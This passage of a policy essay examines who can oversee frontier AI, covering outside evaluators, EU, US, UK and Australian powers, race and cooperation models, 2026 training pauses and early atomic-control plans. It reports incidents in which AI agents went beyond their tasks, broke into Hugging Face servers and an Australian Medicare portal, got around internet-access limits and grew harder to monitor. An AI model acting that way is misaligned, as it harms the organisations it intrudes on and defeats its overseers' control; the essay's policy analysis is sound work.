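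This would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign by lot, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work with several developers. More importantly, a technician can check whether an auditor told the truth by putting a second probe in the chimney. Nobody has an equally good way to test whether a model would deceive its developer. Two honest evaluators could reach different answers, and a regulator who paid for accuracy would not know which to reward. A regulator could more easily repeat simpler checks, such as whether the monitors were running and whether staff followed up alerts. Those checks would have revealed much of what went wrong at OpenAI.

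### Whether oversight should stay with insiders

Defenders of the developers can fairly argue that nobody else has the knowledge or speed to oversee these models. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers three days after getting back onto the internet, so a regulator waiting for a monthly report would have missed the whole attack. Ramos mentions a Trump executive order that calls on developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. She admits that assessing a model in that time would take massive public expertise that governments have not yet built. The order would not necessarily have covered the prototype in July, since OpenAI had no plan to release it.

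Anthropic compares hosting METR's staff to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside a large bank because it understands its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, Clubic reports. One difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

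Ramos accepts that developers need more time to consider the effects of their inventions, but she objects to letting only the companies that profit from a product assess its risks and decide how much risk society should accept. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, is also concerned that developers' decisions should serve the public interest. Both concerns apply even if the companies are honest. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff may sincerely have thought the test was safe to continue, but the people at Hugging Face who bore the risk had no say.

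The need to stop a dangerous run within minutes is a good reason to make developers responsible for the first response, but a much weaker reason to let them decide afterwards whether they stopped it soon enough or whether it was safe to restart. Outside evaluators have time to make those judgements, and at Anthropic they now have much of the access they need. But if METR concluded that a training run was too dangerous and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view and Anthropic could still continue the run.

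## What one government can do

Unlike an outside evaluator such as METR, a government can order a developer to stop, fine it for refusing, or keep its product off the market. The European Union has broad legal powers of this kind, while the United States has most of the companies and chips. The United Kingdom has a skilled testing institute but cannot force developers to use it.

### What the European Union can demand

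The EU is made up of 27 states, but one authority, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Although the EU has postponed the Article 14 duties on human reviewers, its enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can:

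- request information
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a developer to reduce a risk
- impose fines
- request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

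A fine of that size might still not deter the developer. Suppose it expects to earn an extra €1 billion by releasing a model before finishing the safety work, and thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine is 0.5 × €600 million = €300 million, so the developer would still expect to profit from breaking the rules. Forcing the developer to withdraw the model from the European market would be a stronger penalty, because it would also take away some of the earnings.

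The Commission's right of access is stronger than anything METR has negotiated. An implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators looked at. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with a developer in the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the choice.

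In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the developer broke the law. Otherwise the process is slower. *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may then negotiate with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding. Binding promises would be considerably better than the voluntary ones made in September.

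### What the European Union has done

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

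In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. On 6 November, the office sent them more questions. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

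The word "investigating" may overstate what has happened. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. Later that month, campaigners and researchers were still urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, and the Commission had said it would try dialogue first.

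Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing and so cannot report it.

The law may also apply too late. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude an internal prototype like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if courts accept this, the AI Office might have no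 power to make a developer turn on its monitors before an escape. However, developers do have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe before the new powers took effect, reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Political pressure could also hold the office back. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

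### What the United States can order

The United States can act more directly because most frontier developers and their data centres are on its territory. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. He gives no source, so these figures are only a rough guide.

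The government's June order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 showed how quickly it can use this position. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms the order and says it arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). By 13 June, Anthropic had shut off both models for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

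No European authority could have turned off those models worldwide in a day. But that speed is useful only if the decision is sound. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The US government therefore had access to competent testers, but no public procedure connected their findings to its decision. Anthropic wants such orders to follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts, which would also let outsiders check whether the government had a good reason.

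In late 2026 the federal government still relied mainly on individual interventions and voluntary promises. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*) and later signed the White House Accord with six companies. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says in an undated analysis that Washington prefers to shield the industry from regulation. That fits the general policy but not the June order, which was one of the most severe measures any government has taken against a developer.

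Congress could pass a more permanent law. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. It is uncertain whether they will use those majorities to create the regulator Dario Amodei has asked for, and the president could veto a bill.

### What the United Kingdom can test

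In May 2026 the British institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK had no more legal power over the company than the EU did, but Anthropic was willing to give the institute's team access. The institute therefore learned more about the model than the Commission, which had a detailed law it could not yet enforce.

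Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a release based on its test results. The British government committed £100 million over two years when it created the institute, a sum that Chatham House says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. The institute's position is much like METR's, except that it belongs to a government and can pass its findings directly to ministers.

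The June order also showed that a developer's home government can stop it from working with a foreign institute, even if the developer is willing. Taken literally, the order's ban on access by any foreign national would cover the British officials who had helped to test Fable 5. A British law requiring access would not fully solve this, because the developer would then face conflicting orders from London and Washington, and Washington could do it more harm.

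### When the developer is abroad

A government that neither hosts an AI developer nor has early access to its models may not be notified of an incident until months after it happens, as in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. A hearing followed in October.

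The government therefore learned of an intrusion into one of its own services two to four months after it happened. The delay had two parts, which need different remedies. From June to August, OpenAI did not know what had happened, so a law requiring prompt notice would have made no difference. Better monitoring by OpenAI or better detection by the people who ran the portal might have helped. From August to September, OpenAI knew and the government did not. A legal deadline for notice, such as 72 hours, could have removed most of that second delay.

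A government in Australia's position can still secure its own systems, question the company in public, sue it, or pass a law requiring it to report incidents that affect Australians. It can also ban the company's products, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. But a ban would not keep the company's agents off Australian websites, so Australians would lose a useful product without becoming much safer.

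The EU has the same problem despite its greater powers. If it recalled a model from the European market, the developer could keep training and testing it in the United States. The threat of losing European customers might persuade the developer to change how it tests, but the Commission could not directly stop the work there.

### The case that one state is enough

If any single state could secure oversight, it would probably be the United States. It could require a licence for every large training run on its territory. It could also refuse advanced chips to foreign developers that did not accept the same rules, and bar their models from the American market. A foreign developer that escaped one of these measures might be caught by another, since it needs chips to train its model and customers to pay for them. The United States could do all this without negotiations between nearly 200 countries.

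The case for the EU depends on its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules can spread without any treaty. She gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the capacity to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
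- It costs a company more to make different versions of a product than to follow the strictest rules everywhere.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. European customers are valuable and stay in Europe, and a developer that makes a model safer for them has little reason to remove the improvement for everyone else. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Chatham House says the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI, but its evidence is mainly that other governments have not copied the EU's approach. The signatures suggest that the EU may nonetheless be influencing companies.

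The other conditions are more doubtful. An office with 40 safety staff has limited capacity. Training and testing, the stages at which OpenAI's agents escaped, can take place outside Europe. A developer can also release a model everywhere except Europe, since blocking a region is easier than checking every customer's nationality. Meta has not signed the code, and xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds both companies, but only as long as they want European business.

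The chip argument is stronger, because nobody can train a frontier model without many chips. But the United States does not control their production alone. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones largely in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. To keep these chips from a rival, the United States needs the cooperation of at least two other governments. Getting their cooperation is still far easier than reaching a worldwide agreement.

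A large share of the chips also buys less than it seems to. If Miailhe's figures are right, the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, which is an invented rate. A rival with a fifth as much computing power for its best model could then match today's American models in

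log(5) / log(3) ≈ 1.5 years

without buying another chip. It could be sooner if the rival put more of its chips into a single model, copied American methods or stole a model's weights.

The available evidence suggests a shorter lag. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. That range overlaps with Amodei's estimate of the American lead. The institute has less reason to exaggerate than he did, but its figure covers only two models and one kind of ability. The gap could be wider in biology or persuasion, and a developer may have a better unreleased model.

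### Whether a lead gives control or time

A lead of a few months means a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model the United States can regulate. The government could restrict that model and warn everyone else. But it could not stop a Chinese developer from reaching the same level a few months later, and if that developer published the weights, no government could recall them.

Suppose testers find in January that an American model can break into the software most hospitals use. Washington restricts the model at once, and a foreign model with the same ability appears 4 to 7 months later. If hospitals can repair their software in 3 months, they will finish before the foreign model appears. If they need a year, they will be exposed for 5 to 8 months.

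Developers have already used a lead in roughly this way. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, giving those companies a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. This works fairly well for software, because a flaw stays fixed once it is repaired. It would work less well for an engineered pathogen, since seven months is very little time to develop a vaccine and deliver it worldwide.

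The government also has to notice the danger early. If a model has an ability for three months before anyone tests for it, a four-month lead leaves only one month to prepare. The lead would therefore most help a government with good testers and compulsory access to models, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has both. The EU now has compulsory access in law but must still build the capacity to use it.

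### Whose government it is

A state that could stop every dangerous model would still not be overseeing AI on behalf of humanity. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. The other 96% cannot vote for its president, and most of them would have no practical way to challenge a decision by its Commerce Department. The June order was an unusually clear example of this problem because it treated access by foreigners as the danger.

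A government that protected its own citizens from an epidemic would protect everybody else too, so American oversight could protect other countries from the very worst risks, which Americans share. But governments also have to weigh smaller risks against benefits, and the risks and benefits can fall on different people. A model that enriched American companies while making fraud easier in countries with weak police forces might benefit American voters overall, and a government that approved it would be doing what those voters elected it to do.

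The Medicare case involved harm of this smaller kind. Australians had a strong interest in learning about the intrusion quickly, but American voters had little reason to punish their own government for the delay.

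## Whether one actor's restraint holds under competition

When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model for six weeks in November 2026, its rivals could continue with theirs. If one of them overtook Anthropic in that time, the same dangerous abilities might arrive on the same date from a less careful company. This worry underlies the premise that no actor can make up for what it lacks by itself, since an actor can restrain only itself. Simple mathematics helps show when the worry is justified, and the events of 2026 offer a rough test.

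### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its AI affects the outcome. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

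Three more quantities describe the race:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- **μ** is the range of ability. Teams' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. If μ is large, the ablest team usually wins however careful it is. If μ is small, cutting precautions can easily decide the race.

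Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

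s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would prefer complete safety on both sides, because each would still win half the time without a disaster. But neither can bring this about alone, because if one team were completely safe, the other would gain by reducing its own safety slightly.

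The formulas for different amounts of information give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and chooses s = lead / e. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if μ is large and each team knows only its own ability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then unlikely to win.

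The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that there is one finishing line and the first team across it takes the whole prize, that no government fines a careless team, and that the teams cannot make a binding agreement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, questions the first assumption. A race to stay ahead may never end, and a company that comes second can sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research. The three American flagship releases within ten days in November are consistent with this, since coming first did not shut anyone out. The first assumption would become more realistic if AI that helps to build its successors gave the leader a growing advantage.

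### When one team commits to safety

The assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to calculate what happens if one team commits to complete safety, a case they do not analyze. In a race between two teams, A and B, with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information about ability, suppose A announces that it will choose s = 1 and B believes it. B no longer has to sacrifice as much safety to win, so its best choice of s rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. B now wins two-thirds of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

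In this race, B becomes more careful too, rather than undoing A's restraint. A also gains, because it ends up with a working AI 33% of the time, up from 25% when both teams were cutting corners.

But A would gain even more by breaking its promise. If it secretly cut its safety to about 0.70, it would get a working AI 43% of the time. B therefore has good reason to doubt the promise unless someone can check it, which is one use for evaluators inside a company.

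Restraint also achieves much less in a crowded race. If one of five teams commits to complete safety, the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four are still competing with each other. The number of serious rivals therefore matters a great deal. Alberto writes in a September 2026 commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If so, a promise by either company could reduce the risk considerably, but it would do much less if Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are only months behind, as Amodei's estimates suggest.

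### Actors who mean well but disagree

One actor can undo everyone else's restraint even when nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone but form different estimates of it. If any of them can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the action in effect decides for the whole group. For example, in 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits on the grounds that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

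If each of n actors independently has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose ten developers each have a model whose weights would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the danger and publishing. The probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Developers who read the same research and hire from the same small group of people will often be wrong together, like overseers who rely on the same tests. If all ten always made the same mistake at the same time, the chance would be only 5%. The true figure is unknown but probably lies somewhere in between.

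Bostrom and colleagues propose that an actor in this position should become more reluctant to go ahead. It could consider what being the only one in favour would mean, or it could defer to a majority vote. If the ten developers voted and still erred independently, a majority would wrongly favour going ahead only if at least six were wrong at once, which would happen about three times in a million. Obeying national law would not be enough, because the country with the most optimistic officials would let its developers go ahead.

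Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the American war in Vietnam, and most of the others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An employee who wants to expose a danger at an AI company may be in the same position. A developer could accept a vote on releasing its model without requiring its staff to hold a vote before they report a problem.

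The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something good. Under a consensus rule, such as the one in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, a single member can prevent agreement. If each of 128 states has an independent 2% chance of blocking a treaty, the treaty fails with probability

1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 92%

For even a 50% chance of success, each state's chance of blocking would have to be about 0.5%. This is only an illustration, since governments do not decide at random and allies often vote together. It does show how much the subject of a veto matters, because a veto over the release of a dangerous model makes people safer, but one over the treaty that would restrict such releases leaves them exposed.

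### What takes everyone and what one actor can supply

Whether one actor's effort is enough depends on what it is trying to provide. Safety from a pandemic is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished types of public goods by how individual contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett applied these types to cooperation between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His examples are in the third column below, and the last column extends the idea to AI.

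| Type | How much everyone gets | Barrett's example | A possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | As much as the smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | Keeping a dangerous ability out of public hands |
| Summation | The total of all contributions | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Reducing accidents across all developers |
| Best-shot | As much as the largest contribution | Discovering how to make a polio vaccine | Inventing a reliable test for deception in models |

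An American charity paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines, and the whole world now uses them. One developer, university or government institute could likewise invent a good test and publish it without a treaty.

Containing a dangerous ability is much harder. If nine developers guard their weights and a tenth publishes an equally capable model, the nine have achieved little beyond a delay. The campaign to eradicate smallpox shows how difficult such a task can be. It nearly failed, even though no country had a strategic reason to keep the disease, and eradication cost only about $100 million extra over roughly ten years and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

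Hirshleifer's main result seems to suggest the opposite. He found that voluntary contributions fall short least for weakest-link goods, more for summation goods, and most for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed the pattern in experiments, where people left the work to others least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods. Someone who neglects her link in a chain loses the benefit of the whole chain, so she has no incentive to leave the work to others. With a best-shot good, everyone can wait for somebody else to do it. A test for deception might therefore go unfunded even though several companies could easily afford it.

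This is only partly reassuring about containment, because it assumes that everyone values the shared good more than what they could gain by breaking it. A developer might gain customers and influence by publishing its weights. It might also misjudge the danger, as in the unilateralist's curse, and break containment by accident.

For summation goods, Barrett describes how other countries can unintentionally undo one country's effort. A country that cuts its pollution raises costs for its industry, so some production moves abroad and pollution rises there. Economists call this leakage. A developer that withholds a model may likewise lose customers to a rival, which can spend the extra revenue on chips.

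### What the companies did in 2026

The first test came in February, when Anthropic, which had probably emphasized its caution more than any other developer, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic must add as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the leader's rule in the race with full information, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

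That summer, two companies paused some of their training even though neither had a public agreement that its rivals would do the same. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

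In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such pauses were too small, and called for developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, so progress may outrun people's ability to understand it, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of agents can do when it goes beyond its task. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. That scenario is much less certain than the attack itself.

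Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping training altogether. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He wants evaluators inside every frontier company, then common standards and limits among developers in democracies, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

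Amodei cannot supply that year or two himself, because a developer that stops alone can delay new abilities only by as much as its lead. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead and nobody else changes pace. If it stops for six weeks, new abilities arrive six weeks later and it keeps half its lead. If it stops for a year, a rival passes it after three months, so the world gains only those three months and the careful developer ends up behind. By his estimates of how close the developers are, no American company could gain a year by stopping alone, and all of them together could barely do so before Chinese developers caught up.

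The calculation is too pessimistic if rivals learn from the leader. Some developers train their models on a more capable model's answers, a practice called distillation. If the leader releases nothing new, these developers have less to copy and may slow down too.

Amodei has an interest in the question because his company sells the technology and was preparing to list its shares. Ramos suspects that Amodei's proposals may be an attempt to prevent regulation. But according to Devor, Amodei also supports pacing, or even a full pause, enforced by governments, which would be odd if he only wanted to avoid regulation. In November, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. This gives a careful company a reason to keep building, but any company could make the same argument, however careless it was.

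Other leaders' responses fit the theory fairly well. According to Devor, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down but that he feared competitors would not coordinate. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Musk had also backed an appeal for a pause in 2023, the year he launched his own AI company.

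Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed instead to Meta's delay of its own model. He thinks each company can be careful on its own, which contradicts the premise that no single actor can secure meaningful oversight.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Each side treated a call for shared restraint as something that would help the other, which corresponds to high enmity in the race model.

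OpenAI stopped again later in September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. After a pause of some weeks, OpenAI was still able to release a flagship model in November, alongside Anthropic and Google.

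These pauses count against the strong claim that competition makes any restraint by one company impossible. They are weaker evidence that a company will put public safety ahead of its own interests. OpenAI's pause was partly self-protection, because its agents were breaking into other people's computers and more training could have led to more lawsuits and more damage to its own systems. Anthropic's delay in November is a better example because no incident had forced it. But no company has held back long enough to lose its competitive position, so nobody knows whether one would.

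### Changing the game

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can drive companies into a race to the bottom on safety, but they think people can change the companies' incentives. In a simple example, two developers each decide whether to be careful or to skimp on safety. The table shows invented payoffs for one of them.

| | The rival is careful | The rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is careful** | 8 | 0 |
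| **The developer skimps** | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer does better by skimping. If both reason this way, each gets 4, though each could have had 8.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 3 on any developer that skimps. The bottom row becomes 7 and 1. If p is the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

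8p > 7p + 1 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above 50%. With a fine of 5, the bottom row becomes 5 and −1, and being careful is better whatever the rival does.

A fine is only one way to encourage cooperation. Askell and colleagues list five things that make it more likely: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger reward when both do, a smaller loss for a company whose rival cheats, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse outcome for everyone when both cheat. Altman's remark to his staff was about trust. If a credible outsider could tell him that Anthropic was keeping its promises, he would have less reason to fear slowing down.

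Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information can make a race more dangerous, but the two papers concern different information. A leader has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to relax if it learns that a rival is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore do more good by reporting on a company's precautions than by reporting on how capable its next model will be, though the two are hard to separate when precautions depend on capability.

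Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe products expensive. Companies can sometimes help to create such pressure themselves. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body, which has a better reputation than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that fall short.

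Competition law may make it harder for AI companies to agree on restraint. It is meant to stop companies from agreeing to limit output or raise prices, and a court could see an agreement to release models more slowly in much the same way. Ramos raises this problem, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to cooperate, because any company that cheats can expect retaliation. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make competition more like a single-round game, with no later chance to retaliate. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, companies may find it easier to start cooperating now than in a few years.

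A fine also works only on developers the regulator can reach. Suppose the rival in the example is abroad and pays no fine. It will skimp, since that is still its better choice. With a fine of 5, the developer at home will be careful and get 0, while the rival gets 10. The developer would soon complain that its government was helping a foreign competitor, and a government that believed winning at AI would decide which country wins overall would probably listen.

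## How states have tried to keep human control of weapons and biotechnology

A government that cannot enforce fines against a developer abroad must either reach an agreement with that developer's government or accept the risk. Governments have faced this choice before with atomic bombs, genetic engineering and weapons that choose their own targets. These cases can be compared by asking what people wanted to control, who could check compliance, who could block an agreement or a decision, and what resulted.

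### The plan for an atomic authority

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had a handful. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had to work out how the world might control them. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its technical advisers. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

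Their report, which came out that March, rejected the simplest idea, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, because most steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a nuclear power station. An inspector at a national enrichment plant, where engineers concentrate the kind of uranium that splits easily, would have to judge what the owners meant to do with it, and the owners could change their minds after the inspector left.

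The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead:

- It would own or control uranium mines throughout the world.
- It alone would do the dangerous work, such as enriching uranium and making plutonium in bulk.
- Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under its licence.
- It would spread its plants across many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm the others without gaining a decisive lead.

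These rules would have made an inspector's job much easier. If no country may run its own enrichment plant, any such plant is a violation, whatever its owners say it is for.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the proposed international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could escape by using its veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. A treaty would ban the bomb and require its owners to destroy their stocks within three months, and the veto would stay.

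One side would have been exposed whether international control or disarmament came first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building any. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

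Acheson thought that the promise of punishment added nothing and would almost certainly lead the Soviet Union to reject the plan. He may have been right, but a milder plan could easily have failed too, because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in 1945.

### What nuclear inspectors can check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Lilienthal's advisers wanted. It owns no mines and runs no enrichment plants. Its main power comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. The treaty let five countries that already had the weapons keep them. Those five promised to negotiate on disarmament, and they decide for themselves which civilian sites to open to inspectors.

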